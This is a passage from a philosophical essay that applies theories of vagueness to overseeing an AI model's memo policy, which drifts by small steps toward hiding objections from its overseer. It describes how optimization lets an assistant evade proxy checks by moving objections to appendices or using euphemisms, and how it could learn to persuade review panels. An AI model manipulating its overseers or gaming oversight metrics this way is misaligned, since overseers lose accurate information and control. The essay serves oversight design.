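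The corresponding rule for oversight is to approve a policy only if it is acceptable on every admissible definition of manipulation. In the memo example, the overseer would stop at policy 30.

She could accept supervaluationism and still choose a looser rule that blocks only policies that are manipulative on every definition, which would let the assistant reach policy 69. The argument for the stricter rule is that when she approves a policy, she tells other people that the assistant's influence is acceptable, and by the supervaluationist's standard that is true only up to policy 30.

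The drawback is that she refuses policies 31 to 69, including policy 31, which is acceptable on 39 of the 40 definitions. She may refuse even more if the definitions concern different features. For example, a reminder about a real deadline might count as pressure on one definition, and a summary at the top of a memo might count as misdirection on another. Suppose she uses ten definitions, each of which wrongly excludes 5 percent of harmless updates. She rejects only 5 percent of harmless updates if the definitions all exclude the same ones, but $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent, if their errors are independent.

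The rule can block improvements. Suppose the assistant is at policy 50 when the overseer adopts the rule, and the developer proposes policy 45. Policy 45 is manipulative on some definitions, so the overseer would have to refuse it and leave policy 50, which is worse, in use. She can avoid this by also allowing any update that no definition counts as a change from acceptable to manipulative. That exception lets the assistant move back towards policy 30 but not away from it.

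Keefe treats settling a borderline case by stipulation as narrowing the set of relevant precisifications. If the developer and the overseer agree to count policy 40 as acceptable, definitions with an earlier cut-off are excluded, and policies 31 to 39 also become acceptable. Policy 41 remains open. But if they made a new stipulation with every release, they could reach policy 69 without contradicting any definition that remained. The overseer should therefore treat each stipulation as a change to her standard, not as a routine part of approving an update.

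### A third verdict

Three-valued theories count borderline sentences as "indeterminate" and calculate the status of a compound sentence from the status of its parts. Under the most widely used rules, "if policy 50 is acceptable, so is policy 51" is indeterminate because both halves are. The same 40 premises are therefore indeterminate rather than true. If indeterminate premises were counted as good enough to reason from, the argument would be invalid, because it would fail at the step from policy 69, which is indeterminate, to policy 70, which is plainly not acceptable.

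An overseer could likewise add a third verdict, "borderline, escalate", which sends the update to a senior panel. Routine approvals would then end at about policy 30. There is no yes-or-no answer to whether policy 50 is manipulative, but the panel can consider how useful the update is, how easily the developer could reverse it and whether there is a better alternative.

Escalation doesn't end the drift if the panel approves policy 31 and then approves policy 32 because it resembles policy 31. To prevent this, the organization could refuse to treat the panel's approvals as precedents. It should also count escalations, because a growing number suggests that the assistant is drifting even if each one is well justified.

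Fine's objection is that the status of a sentence's parts doesn't settle the status of the whole. Suppose a blob of color is on the border between pink and red, and is also a borderline case of "small". Then "The blob is pink and small" is indeterminate, but "The blob is pink and red" is false because nothing can be both, even though each part of both sentences is indeterminate.

The same problem arises in the memo series. Each half of "Policy 45 is acceptable and policy 40 is manipulative" is indeterminate, but the whole sentence must be false, because policy 45 hides more. A panel that considered each case separately could still approve policy 45 in March and reject policy 40 in June. It needs a rule that whenever it approves a version, it also approves every version that is better in the relevant respect.

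### Degrees of acceptability

On degree theories, a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Suppose policy $k$ is acceptable to degree $1 - k/100$, so that policy 0 has degree 1, policy 50 has degree 0.5 and policy 100 has degree 0. (If policies up to 30 were fully acceptable and those from 70 fully manipulative, the degree would fall by 0.025 at each of the 40 steps between them. The reasoning would be the same.)

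Write $|P|$ for the degree to which $P$ is true. A common rule for conditionals, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, is

$$|P \rightarrow Q| = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |P| \le |Q| \\ 1 - |P| + |Q| & \text{if } |P| > |Q|. \end{cases}$$

Each of the 100 "if" premises is then true to degree 0.99, because acceptability falls by 0.01 at each step. This would explain why every premise seems true. But the losses add up, so the conclusion that policy 100 is acceptable is true to degree 0.

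Degree theorists disagree about what this implies for logic. One proposal is that in a valid argument, the conclusion is never less true than the least true premise. This makes the sorites argument invalid, but it also invalidates inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". For example, if $P$ has degree 0.5 and $Q$ has degree 0.2, the conditional has degree 0.7, so the conclusion is less true than either premise.

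Another proposal requires only that fully true premises lead to a fully true conclusion. The sorites argument is then valid, but its validity does not guarantee anything about the conclusion when the premises are true only to degree 0.99. Edgington (1997), who has a different theory in *Vagueness by degrees*, complains that both proposals leave people "inferentially impotent in the presence of vagueness".

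*Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (Smith 2008) offers a third definition of validity, on which premises truer than 0.5 guarantee a conclusion true to at least degree 0.5. Keefe objects that this allows a step from nearly true premises to a conclusion that is barely half true. Smith also uses a different rule for conditionals, which makes "if policy 50 is acceptable, so is policy 51" true only to degree 0.5, so he can't say that this premise seems true because it is nearly true.

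### Edgington's sum rule

Edgington uses "verities", degrees of closeness to clear truth that behave mathematically like probabilities. If an argument with premises $P_1, \ldots, P_n$ and conclusion $C$ is valid, and $v$ stands for verity, then

$$1 - v(C) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - v(P_i)\bigr).$$

The conclusion falls short of clear truth by no more than the premises do in total. Ernest Adams had proved the same result for probabilities. His result explains how a careful author can believe every sentence in her book and still expect a mistake somewhere, since the small doubts add up.

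Thinking of verity as the share of precisifications on which a statement is true shows why the rule holds. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only on precisifications where at least one premise is false. The share on which it is false therefore can't be greater than the sum of the shares on which each premise is false.

To apply the rule to the memos, we can read each "if" premise as a *material conditional*, which says only that it is not the case that policy $k$ is acceptable and policy $k+1$ isn't. The verity of the combination it excludes is the difference between the two policies' verities, or 0.01, so each premise has verity 0.99. After $n$ steps,

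$$v(A(n)) \ge 1 - 0.01n.$$

The rule guarantees a verity of at least 0.95 after five steps and 0.7 after 30, but after 100 steps it guarantees nothing.

How close the premises are to true depends on how the conditional is read. Edgington also uses *conditional verity*, the verity of "policy $k+1$ is acceptable" once one has decided to count policy $k$ as acceptable. With these numbers, it is 0.98 for the step from policy 50 to 51, but 0.5 from 98 to 99 and 0 from 99 to 100, so the last premises are not nearly true on this reading.

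Verities avoid the problem that Fine raised for three-valued theories. "Policy 45 is acceptable and policy 40 is manipulative" has verity 0. The usual fuzzy rule gives it 0.4, because a conjunction gets the degree of its less true half. Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, says that defenders of fuzzy theories have answered this type of objection several times without settling the matter, and tries to settle it.

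Keefe's main objection is that Edgington's theory gives verity 0 to the general claim that no small step ever makes a difference, yet people find this claim as convincing as its instances. Edgington considers the long list of conditionals more basic. Keefe replies that people haven't examined most of the conditionals, and believe them because they already accept the general claim. Some fuzzy theories instead give a general claim the degree of its least true instance, here 0.99. But then two premises, with degrees 1 and 0.99, are enough to reach a conclusion with degree 0, so the argument's failure can't be due to the number of premises.

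Keefe objects to using degrees to explain why tolerance seems true. An overseer can use the sum rule without accepting that explanation. But the objection also shows that how convincing a complex claim feels is a poor guide to its verity, so an overseer who feels sure that "this update makes no real difference" still has to measure the change.

### A budget for change

The sum rule gives the overseer a way to limit cumulative drift. Let $a_0$ be the acceptability of the first version and $\ell_i$ the loss from update $i$, meaning the amount by which "if the previous version was acceptable, so is this one" falls short of verity 1. The acceptability of version $n$ is then at least

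$$a_0 - (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \cdots + \ell_n).$$

If the first version has acceptability 1 and the overseer wants every later version to stay at 0.7 or above, the losses can total at most 0.3. That allows 30 updates that each lose 0.01 or 300 that each lose 0.001, so the developer gains nothing by splitting a change into smaller ones.

This holds only if she charges for every loss, however small. Suppose she rounds losses below 0.005 down to zero, which is the decision rule from the sorites argument in another form. The developer could then divide each step between neighboring policies into three updates and go from policy 0 to policy 100 without being charged.

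Like any sum of step sizes, the budget can overstate the total change. If the assistant alternates between policies 0 and 1, each move up adds 0.01 to the sum and each move down adds nothing, so about 60 updates use up the budget of 0.3. The budget is therefore most useful when the overseer can't compare the current version directly with the first, for instance if the assistant's work has changed too much for the old tests to apply.

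Once the budget has run out, a full assessment of the current version can replace the running estimate, but it should not restore the original allowance. If the assessment finds an acceptability of 0.72, the overseer can allow a further drop of only 0.02 before it reaches 0.7, not the original 0.3.

Outside the memo example, it isn't clear where the numbers would come from. Decock and Douven (2017) argue that verities may derive from how our concepts relate to each other, and that this makes a probabilistic structure plausible. But an overseer still couldn't work out from this how many unwanted reminders are as bad as one hidden objection. There may be no answer, just as it may be impossible to say which of two reddish patches is redder when they differ in hue and brightness (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The overseer can avoid some of these comparisons by keeping separate budgets,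 perhaps 0.2 for omissions and 0.1 for pressure, but she would still have to decide how to divide the total.

### The effect of optimization

If the assistant's score is the overseer's approval rate, training will push against whichever rule she adopts. Under a hard limit at policy 30, the highest-scoring permitted policy is policy 30, where she approves 66 percent of the plans instead of 60. She should therefore expect the assistant to end up at the limit, where a small measurement error matters most.

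Selection also makes such errors more likely to get through. Suppose an audit of omissions has a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the developer submits 100 versions that all omit 34 percent. Each version has about a 2.3 percent chance of a reading of 30 percent or less, but the chance that at least one passes is about 90 percent. A fresh audit of the version that passed would usually reveal the error, since its chance of passing is again about 2.3 percent.

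Requiring agreement among many definitions helps against tactics that a single definition misses, such as moving objections to an appendix, because a new tactic has to satisfy every definition. Escalation helps less if the developer trains the assistant on the panel's decisions, because the assistant may learn to persuade the panel.

The developer could instead subtract a penalty that grows with the degree of manipulation. Suppose the score of policy $k$, leaving out the constant 60, is

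$$0.2k - \lambda\left(\frac{k}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then $k = 1000/\lambda$, as long as this is no more than 100. With $\lambda = 50$, the assistant settles at policy 20. The first omissions are almost free, since policy 1 gains 0.2 points and loses only 0.005. Policy 0 scores best only if $\lambda$ is above 2,000.

The result also depends on how much reward each step adds. If each step raised the score by one point instead of 0.2, perhaps because the developer gives more weight to large projects, the best policy with $\lambda = 50$ would be policy 100. The assistant would then be most manipulative about the most important plans. A penalty combined with a hard limit works better than either alone, because the penalty keeps the assistant at policy 20 for ordinary plans and the limit stops it from going past policy 30 however large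 the reward.

Optimization also tends to use up a cumulative budget. Every update that hides more objections raises approval, so the developer should expect the assistant to reach the limit of 0.3. The budget doesn't limit kinds of influence that it doesn't measure, so training will favor them.

### Vagueness at the new edges

All these rules depend on boundaries that are themselves vague. If an admissible definition can make policy 30 the last acceptable policy, it is hard to deny that another can stop at policy 29. The same reasoning leads to policy 28 and eventually to policy 0. An overseer who required every admissible definition to agree could then approve only complete memos.

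The line between approving an update and escalating it is just as vague. Degree theories have a similar difficulty, because some policy has to be the first with an acceptability below 1.

Fine considers that if the levels of vagueness end somewhere, one can treat anything borderline at any level as a clear borderline case. Otherwise, the set of admissible precisifications is itself vague. The first possibility suggests that an overseer who isn't sure whether to escalate an update should escalate it. But Fine says that people's intuitions fail after the second or third level, so the overseer can't follow this advice through every level.

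Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, questions whether there is such a hierarchy. He finds it plausible that introducing a word for borderline cases wouldn't make language precise, but doubts that this establishes an endless series of kinds of borderline case. If he is right, the overseer has only one borderline region to deal with, though she still can't say exactly where it begins.

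In *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), Keefe replies that "admissible" is itself vague, and that a theory of vagueness may use vague words. She can then treat the slide to policy 0 like the original sorites argument. However "admissible" is made exact, there is a strictest admissible definition, so the claim that one can always move the cut-off one policy lower is false. The overseer can still confidently approve policy 10 and refuse policy 50.

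Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, argues that Keefe's theory fails to account for higher-order vagueness and that fuzzy logic may do better. Keefe's reply is consistent, but it applies to "admissible" the same claim that critics rejected at the first level, that there can be a cut-off without any particular step being the cut-off. Those critics have no new reason to accept it at the next level.

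Smith divides higher-order vagueness into two problems. The *jolt problem* is that a theory may imply a sudden change from clear cases to other cases, and the *location problem* is that nothing seems to determine where the change occurs. He solves the jolt problem by replacing tolerance with *Closeness*, the principle that if two cases are very similar in the respects relevant to a word, statements applying the word to them are very similar in truth. A fall in acceptability from 1 to 0.975 does not count as a jolt. He thinks people who ask for borderline cases of borderline cases really want a gradual transition, which degrees already supply.

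Smith answers the location problem by denying that any single assignment of degrees is correct. Policy 50 might be acceptable to degree 0.4 on one assignment and 0.6 on another, and nothing in how people use "acceptable" decides between them. In a review of Smith's book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* that shares its title, Fermüller (2010) doubts that this accounts for everything. Some linguists want to explain how "definitely very tall" differs in meaning from "very definitely tall", and Smith's theory may not be able to do so. Epistemicists would reject Closeness itself, because on their view a single step across the hidden line turns an entirely true statement into an entirely false one.

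Closeness would still be a safer principle for an overseer than tolerance. It implies that a tiny update makes at most a tiny difference to acceptability, but a hundred such differences can add up to a large one. It also makes mistakes about the edge less serious. If acceptability falls by at most 0.025 per step on every acceptable assignment, an overseer who stops at policy 31 instead of policy 30 loses at most 0.025 in acceptability. She can allow for her uncertainty about the right assignment by assuming that each update causes the largest loss it has on any of them.

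## If context shifts, if inferences cannot be chained, or if the concept is replaced

Epistemicists, supervaluationists and degree theorists judge the whole series of memo policies by a single standard. *Contextualists* think the standard changes as people go through the series.

Some shifts of this kind are familiar. In *Shifting Sands*, Graff (2000) imagines an actor auditioning to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair at all. The casting agent turns him away because he isn't bald. The next day he auditions to play Mikhail Gorbachev, who had some hair but little on top, and the same agent tells him that at least he is bald. Both statements can be true, because the agent applies a stricter standard on the first day. The agent compares him with men in general both times, whereas the comparison group changes between "tall for a jockey" and "tall for a basketball player".

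### Why each pair looks alike

Contextualists add that comparing two things can change the standard. Under Graff's proposed "similarity constraint", if the similarity between two things stands out to people, they cannot be using a standard on which a vague word applies to one but not the other.

Suppose that, by the overseer's standard, policy 50 is the last one whose influence is acceptable. When she compares policies 50 and 51 side by side, their similarity stands out and the boundary moves, perhaps to just after policy 58. If she then compares policies 58 and 59, it moves again. She never finds the boundary because, as Graff puts it, "the boundary can never be where we are looking".

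Write $A_c(k)$ for "policy $k$ is acceptable by the standard in force in context $c$", and $c_k$ for the context in which someone compares policy $k$ with policy $k+1$. For every $k$,

$$A_{c_k}(k) \rightarrow A_{c_k}(k+1).$$

The sorites argument works only if all 100 of these conditionals are true in a single context. But in any context where policy 0 counts as acceptable and policy 100 as manipulative, there is a last acceptable policy, and the conditional linking it to the next policy is false. People believe the general principle because each instance is true at the moment they check it.

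Graff illustrates this with an art collector who keeps red paintings in one room and orange ones in another. She receives a painting that runs gradually from red to orange and decides to cut it in half. If she cuts without thinking, she can hang the halves in separate rooms and truly say that one room contains only red and the other only orange. But if she deliberates about where to cut, she finds that the pigments on the two sides of any proposed cut look too similar to separate.

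Contextualists disagree about what shifts the standard. Hans Kamp (1981), who introduced the approach, and Scott Soames (1999) held that the standard shifts if the speakers have accepted that the word applies to one of two similar things. Graff objects that the collector could then not truly call the edge of one half orange and the edge of the other red, even years after anyone last compared them.

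On Kamp's version of the tolerance principle, an overseer's approval on the record extends to the next similar policy, but on Graff's version it extends only while she is attending to the similarity. A rolling comparison meets both conditions, because she has already approved the previous policy and sees it beside the new one.

Kamp's version also requires an unusual account of what "every" means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He counts every instance of tolerance as true in its own context but the general claim as false, because adding that claim to what the speakers have accepted would make the context incoherent. Stewart Shapiro's (2006) contextualist theory instead uses a variant of supervaluationist logic. *Contextualism and the Principle of Tolerance* tries to explain the appeal of the sorites without relying on tolerance at all.

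Graff attributes shifts in the standard to people's interests. If Smith wants to make a cup of coffee, it seems absurd that one grain of ground coffee could determine whether he has enough, but it isn't absurd if he wants to tip a finely calibrated balance. Similarly, an overseer who wants to finish her reviews quickly has little reason to distinguish between 82 omissions and 84. If she wants to keep the assistant below a fixed limit, two omissions can matter, just as one grain can matter on the balance.

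### Fixing the context

*Contextualism, Disagreement and Communication* (2009) discusses "semantic license", the thesis that speakers may correctly judge a borderline case either way. If the thesis is true, an overseer who calls policy 45 acceptable in March and manipulative in June may be right both times. This does little harm in conversation, but in a release process it means that a developer who keeps submitting the same version will eventually have it reviewed in a lenient context.

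The remedy is to fix the context by writing down the standard, attaching sample memos that meet it and samples that don't, and judging every version against those samples instead of its predecessor. The passing and failing samples must differ enough from each other. If the document lists a memo from policy 40 as acceptable and one from policy 42 as unacceptable, a memo from policy 41 closely resembles both, and no standard can satisfy the similarity constraint for both pairs. The overseer is less likely to face that conflict with samples from policies 20 and 60, but the document must also include instructions for handling the versions in between.

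A fixed context doesn't make the standard exact. Åkerman and Greenough (2010), in *Hold the context fixed, vagueness still remains*, discuss what they call the "simple objection" to contextualism, that a word remains vague even if the context doesn't change. The objection challenges the claim that vagueness consists in shifts of context. Reviewers will therefore still disagree about policy 45 after reading the samples, but they will at least be disagreeing about the same standard in June as in March.

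Critics of Raffman's 1994 version object that it explains only the forced march, while the paradox also arises for a list of heights or ages that nobody is classifying. This is a serious problem for a theory of vagueness, but it matters less to an overseer, who has to give one verdict after another.

### Stanley's objection

Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, argues that a shifting standard can't explain why sorites reasoning is convincing. He is criticizing the view that vague words are *indexicals*, words such as "here" and "now" whose content depends on the context of use. If someone says "Hannah lives here and Bill does too", the listener has to supply the omitted words "lives here" with the same content, so the speaker must mean that Bill lives in the same place as Hannah.

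A sorites argument can leave out words in the same way: "If policy 0 is acceptable, then policy 1 is too, and if policy 1 is, then policy 2 is", and so on. The word "acceptable" occurs only once, so if it behaves like "here", its standard can't shift from clause to clause. Yet the argument is as tempting as it is when the word is repeated.

Raffman (2005) replied that vague words are not indexicals. She compared them with "big" in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea". The second half leaves out "big", but nobody thinks the speaker means the flea is big for an elephant. Gert (2008), in *Vague terms, indexicals, and vague indexicals*, suggested instead that vague words may be a special kind of indexical that doesn't follow Stanley's rule.

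Raffman's example shows that a standard can change without the word being repeated, but it involves elephants and fleas, which are different kinds of animal, while neighboring policies produce memos of the same kind. In *Vagueness, contextualism, and ellipsis*, Elbourne (2019) gives a counterexample in which only time passes. A commentator at a car race says that Jones is the current leader and then, as another driver overtakes him, "wait, now Smith is!" The missing words include "current", which now refers to a later moment. So Stanley's rule has exceptions, but these examples don't prove that "heap" or "acceptable" is also an exception.

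In a variant of Stanley's argument, the speaker tries to keep the standard fixed by referring to it. She says that the first man in a line is tall "relative to the current standings of the relevant contextual factors" and then continues as before. Elbourne doubts that referring to these factors fixes them, because they operate below awareness and nobody knows exactly what they are. The same doubt applies to a release policy that tells reviewers to use "our current standard", since each reviewer could take the phrase to mean whatever standard she has that day. The policy therefore needs to include dated sample memos produced under the intended standard, as well as a reference to it.

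### Several permissible places to stop

Raffman later gave up contextualism for the *multiple-range theory*, which she set out in a 2014 book. On this theory, a word is vague because competent speakers can stop applying it at several places in the same series, even in the same context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "old" applied to ballerinas in 2024. On a list of ages from 60 down to 20, one speaker may stop at 33 and another at 32, and neither makes a mistake.

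Each stopping place gives the word a *range of application*, such as the ages from 60 to 33. A statement that applies the word to a case is true relative to the ranges that include the case and false relative to the others. For example, "policy 45 is acceptable" is true relative to a range that ends at policy 50 and false relative to one that ends at policy 40. Anyone evaluating an argument must use the same range for every line, just as they must keep to one meaning of "bank" throughout. Every range has a last member, so the tolerance principle is false relative to all of them.

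This resembles supervaluationism, but Raffman doesn't add a further kind of truth, defined as truth on every range. She also distinguishes a speaker's stopping place, which is arbitrary and binds nobody else, from a boundary, which would bind all speakers, so that anyone who went past it would be wrong.

Raffman suggests that people confuse the tolerance principle with the weaker claim that any difference in treatment between neighboring cases is *arbitrary*. The weaker claim is true, but an arbitrary difference may still be permissible. If the overseer stops at policy 42 and the developer asks what is wrong with policy 43, she can admit that she might as well have stopped one policy later without conceding a mistake. The developer also can't defend approving everything by pointing out that she didn't have to stop at any particular step, because using the word competently requires stopping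 somewhere.

Because competent overseers are free to stop in different places, sharing the work among them creates a risk. Suppose one would stop at policy 42, a second at 55 and a third at 68. If the developer takes each rejected version to the next overseer, the assistant reaches policy 68, even though all three applied the word correctly and consistently. The organization has switched ranges in the middle of the series. To prevent this, it has to treat the first overseer's stop as binding on the others, although the meaning of the word doesn't require that.

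### Strict and tolerant truth

*Tolerant, Classical, Strict* (Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, 2012) keeps the tolerance principle but restricts how people may combine inferences. It starts with someone who must draw the best line he can between tall and not tall. He may then adjust his verdict on anyone who looks about as tall as somebody on the other side.

In the memo example, write $A(k)$ if policy $k$ is on the acceptable side of the line the overseer would draw if forced to, and $j \sim k$ if policies $j$ and $k$ are similar enough to count as alike. Each policy is similar to itself, and similarity works in both directions, but a chain of similar policies can connect two very different ones. Then:

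- "Policy $k$ is acceptable" is *strictly* true if $A(j)$ holds for every $j \sim k$.
- It is *tolerantly* true if $A(j)$ holds for at least one $j \sim k$.

A denial is tolerantly true when the statement it denies isn't strictly true, and strictly true when the statement isn't even tolerantly true.

Suppose the overseer would draw the line after policy 50 and treats policies as similar if they are at most 20 apart. "Acceptable" is then strictly true of policies up to 30 and tolerantly true of policies up to 70. Policies 31 to 70 are borderline, and "acceptable" and "not acceptable" are both tolerantly true of each.

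Cobreros and colleagues prefer a definition of validity on which strictly true premises guarantee a conclusion that is at least tolerantly true. Their paper *Vagueness, truth and permissive consequence* calls inferences that lower the standard in this way "permissive". From "policy 30 is acceptable" and "policies 30 and 50 are similar", the overseer may infer that policy 50 is acceptable. But this conclusion is only tolerantly true, so she can't use it as a premise in the next inference.

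### How far a strict verdict carries

A conclusion can't serve as a new premise, but a strict verdict still guarantees something about policies up to two similarity steps away. Suppose policy $a$ is strictly acceptable and $a \sim b \sim c$.

1. Everything similar to $a$ is on the acceptable side of the line, so $b$ is.
2. Since $c$ is similar to $b$, it is similar to something on the acceptable side, so $c$ is tolerantly acceptable.

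A third step is not guaranteed. Cobreros and colleagues show this with four items in a row, where the first two are on the acceptable side. The first is strictly acceptable, the third is tolerantly acceptable, and the fourth is neither. They add that if similarity didn't have to hold in both directions, one could guarantee a single step without guaranteeing two.

In the table, the line is drawn after policy 50. Each sequence starts from the last strictly acceptable policy, and each step goes to the farthest policy that still counts as similar. The policies in the last column are not even tolerantly acceptable.

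| Largest difference that counts as similar | Last strictly acceptable policy | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| 5 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

With this logic, each of the 100 "if" premises in the sorites argument is tolerantly true. If similarity means a difference of at most 20, the 41 premises that start from policies 30 to 70 are not strictly true. The argument is valid, but those premises fall short of the required standard. Cobreros and colleagues think tolerance seems true because people charitably interpret it in the tolerant sense, the only sense in which it could be true.

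One objection is that strict truth is too demanding. Even "if policy 50 is acceptable, then policy 50 is acceptable" isn't strictly true, because policy 50 is borderline. Another is that logical consequence ought to allow chaining, which Michael Dummett thought any notion of proof requires. Cobreros and colleagues answer him with a working proof system for their logic, and treat whether to call the relation "consequence" as a matter of terminology.

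The theory also covers only the first level of vagueness. It treats similarity as exact, so the example has a sharp boundary between policy 30, which is strictly acceptable, and policy 31, which isn't. The line after policy 50 comes from the overseer's forced choice, which could change if she saw the versions in a different order.

### Approvals that can't support further approvals

The ban on chaining suggests that overseers should not approve a version for its similarity to one that was itself approved only for similarity. Each such approval would have to compare the new version with one that passed a full assessment, much as the EU's Code of Practice requires of its safe reference models.

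Suppose policy 10 has passed a full assessment and policies count as similar if their numbers differ by at most five. The overseer may approve policy 15 by similarity, but policy 16 needs its own assessment. If each approval could support the next, just 18 such approvals could take the assistant from policy 10 to policy 100.

The logic permits two steps from the assessed version, but one is the better limit. The table shows that one step from a strictly acceptable policy never crosses the line the overseer would draw if forced to draw one, but a second step can.

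A policy that passes its own full assessment can become the new reference. With a threshold of five and a line after policy 50, the reference can move as far as policy 45, the last strictly acceptable one, so approvals by similarity end at policy 50. To find policy 45 strictly acceptable, the overseer must consider and be willing to accept both its memos and those of slightly worse policies. She must also judge it by the written standard and sample memos. If she passes it because it is close to the last policy she assessed, the full assessments themselves form a chain.

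The record should specify which kind of approval each version received, because the word "acceptable" doesn't distinguish between them. Cobreros and colleagues propose that listeners interpret a vague statement strictly unless it couldn't be true on that reading. They cite an experiment in which Sam Alxatib and Jeffry Pelletier showed people a picture of five men of different heights. About 45 percent judged it true that the man of middle height was "tall and not tall". Of those, 32 percent also judged "tall" and "not tall" each to be false of him when considered separately.

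This pattern makes sense if they interpreted the contradiction tolerantly and the simple descriptions strictly. The evidence is mixed, however. In another study, by Phil Serchuk and colleagues, people read about a woman who was between clearly rich and clearly not rich. Only about 19 percent accepted that she was "rich and not rich", though participants in this study had more answers to choose from and no picture. If the proposal is right, a manager who reads that policy 50 is "acceptable" will think the overseer means it is clearly acceptable, even if the overseer approved it only because it resembled something else.

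### Incoherent and empty words

Some philosophers accept that the paradox has no solution. Dummett (1975) concluded that vague words for observable qualities are incoherent if their use depends on whether things look the same, because each item in a series can look the same as the next while the first and last look different. His argument applies to a standard such as "memos that look equally fair to the overseer must receive the same verdict", though, like Wright's argument about color words, it doesn't apply directly to "manipulative". A developer who wrote that standard into the release rules would be requiring reviewers to follow the sorites argument.

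Unger and Wheeler deny that anything is a heap, so they reject the claim that a million grains make one. They avoid the contradiction that comes from running the sorites argument in both directions by accepting only arguments that a word does not apply.

On their view, the overseer would lose the term "honest persuasion" as well as "manipulation", because both are vague. She would still have to choose between a memo that reports every objection and one that reports none, and she would need other words to describe the difference.

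### Replacing the word with measurements

Gottlob Frege, Bertrand Russell and W. V. Quine thought it better to replace vague words than to reason with them. Frege said a concept without a sharp boundary was not really a concept, and compared it to an area that fades into its background. Quine granted that giving up vague words is a loss, but thought the loss worth accepting to keep what he called the "sweet simplicity" of ordinary logic.

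For the assistant, this would mean replacing "manipulation" with *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for it. The developer might combine the earlier limit of 40 percent on omissions with a limit of two reminders per memo. The sorites argument then has no appeal, because policy 40 plainly passes and policy 41 plainly fails. Auditors also reach the same verdict, and small steps can't get around the limit as long as nobody changes it.

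The developer has removed the vagueness from the test but not from the judgment about where to set the limit, which could itself drift.

A more serious problem is what the proxies leave out. Suppose again that the overseer's approval rate rises steadily from 60 percent if she reads every objection to 80 percent if she reads none. An assistant that omits 40 percent of the objections and presents the rest clearly gets an approval rate of 68 percent. A second assistant that omits the same 40 percent and moves the rest to an appendix she never opens gets 80 percent, as policy 100 does. The second assistant passes the test, and training for approval will favor it.

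The limit may even have caused the change. If leaving out a fact is easier to learn than hiding it in an appendix, an assistant without a limit would mostly omit facts. Once omitting facts no longer raises approval, hiding them becomes the next best option. An auditor could have counted omissions against a list, but now she has to judge whether anyone is likely to read a fact on page 30.

A rule that every objection must appear on the first page would end that tactic, but the assistant could then describe a likely bankruptcy as "some budget variance". Williams and Carroll's filter for problematic conversations sometimes led to the same problem, because training rewards whatever influence the test doesn't detect.

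A proxy is harder to evade if it measures the memo's effect on the overseer instead of a feature of the text. An auditor could take a random sample of approved plans, explain every known objection to the overseer and ask whether she still approves. The *reversal rate* is the share of approvals she withdraws. If objections can only turn her against a plan, an overseer who approves 80 plans out of 100 without reading any objections will withdraw 20 of those approvals, a rate of 25 percent. A limit of 2 percent would allow the assistant to keep only about 6 percent of the objections from her, whether by omitting them, putting them in an appendix or obscuring them with euphemisms.

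The reversal rate also misses some kinds of influence. An overseer who approved a plan because of repeated reminders may be too embarrassed to withdraw her approval. If she has learned from years of one-sided memos not to care about objections, the auditor's list won't change her mind. Training that rewards both approval and a low reversal rate would favor assistants that influence her in these ways.

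The developer therefore still needs the vague word, if only to check the exact proxies that replaced it. He can regularly give reviewers a random sample of memos that passed every proxy and ask them to identify the manipulative ones, using the written standard and its samples. If they pick out 4 of 200 in January and 30 of 200 in June, the assistant has probably found a way to manipulate that the proxies don't measure. He should keep these verdicts out of the training score, or the assistant will learn to satisfy the reviewers too.

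## Choosing a stopping point when no step demands one

An overseer may measure every update accurately and still not know when to stop approving them. If each one brings a clear benefit and does hardly any harm, she has a good reason to approve it, but the harm may add up to more than she would ever have accepted.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who permanently wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting, which earns him $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Neighboring settings feel the same to him, while the highest are agonizing. Each week he seems to have a good reason to turn the dial, because $10,000 is worth more than a difference he can't feel. Yet if he keeps turning it, he will end up in so much pain that he would gladly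 return all the money to go back to 0.

Quinn thought most people were in a similar position. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he mentions the extra bite of food that doesn't make anyone look fatter and the pleasant moments of idleness that add up to a wasted life.

The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on, but he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. These preferences are irrational under standard theories of rational choice, which require preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers B to A and C to B must also prefer C to A. Quinn thought the preferences were reasonable, and concluded that the self-torturer should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it.

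### Projects without a point of failure

*Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) compares the self-torturer to someone writing a book. On a Sunday afternoon, the writer can read one more newspaper article and still finish the book. If she read another article every time she preferred that to writing, she would never finish, but no single article would ruin the project.

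Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast the author's project with buying milk on the way home. If a man's route passes seven shops and he hasn't stopped at the first six, he has to stop at the seventh. The author never reaches a last chance like this. They call projects like hers *vague*, because nothing marks the exact point at which they succeed or fail.

On their account, a vague project comes with a requirement and a set of permissions. The author is required to write often enough to finish an acceptable book. She is permitted to write on a particular afternoon even if, considering that afternoon alone, she would rather do something else. If she never writes, she is irrational, even though none of her individual decisions was irrational.

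The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living relatively free of pain. He must stop at a setting that is acceptable for both, and he may refuse an offer before the pain becomes unacceptable, even though he would prefer the money at that moment.

This permission depends on the offers coming in a series. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, who has mild back pain and can earn $100,000 by accepting one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Because nobody will repeat the offer, he has no reason to refuse. The self-torturer may refuse an equally good offer because accepting every offer of that kind would ruin him.

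An overseer may likewise refuse an update without finding any fault in it, as the multiple-range theory allows, but she still needs a way to decide when to stop.

### Is the puzzle another sorites?

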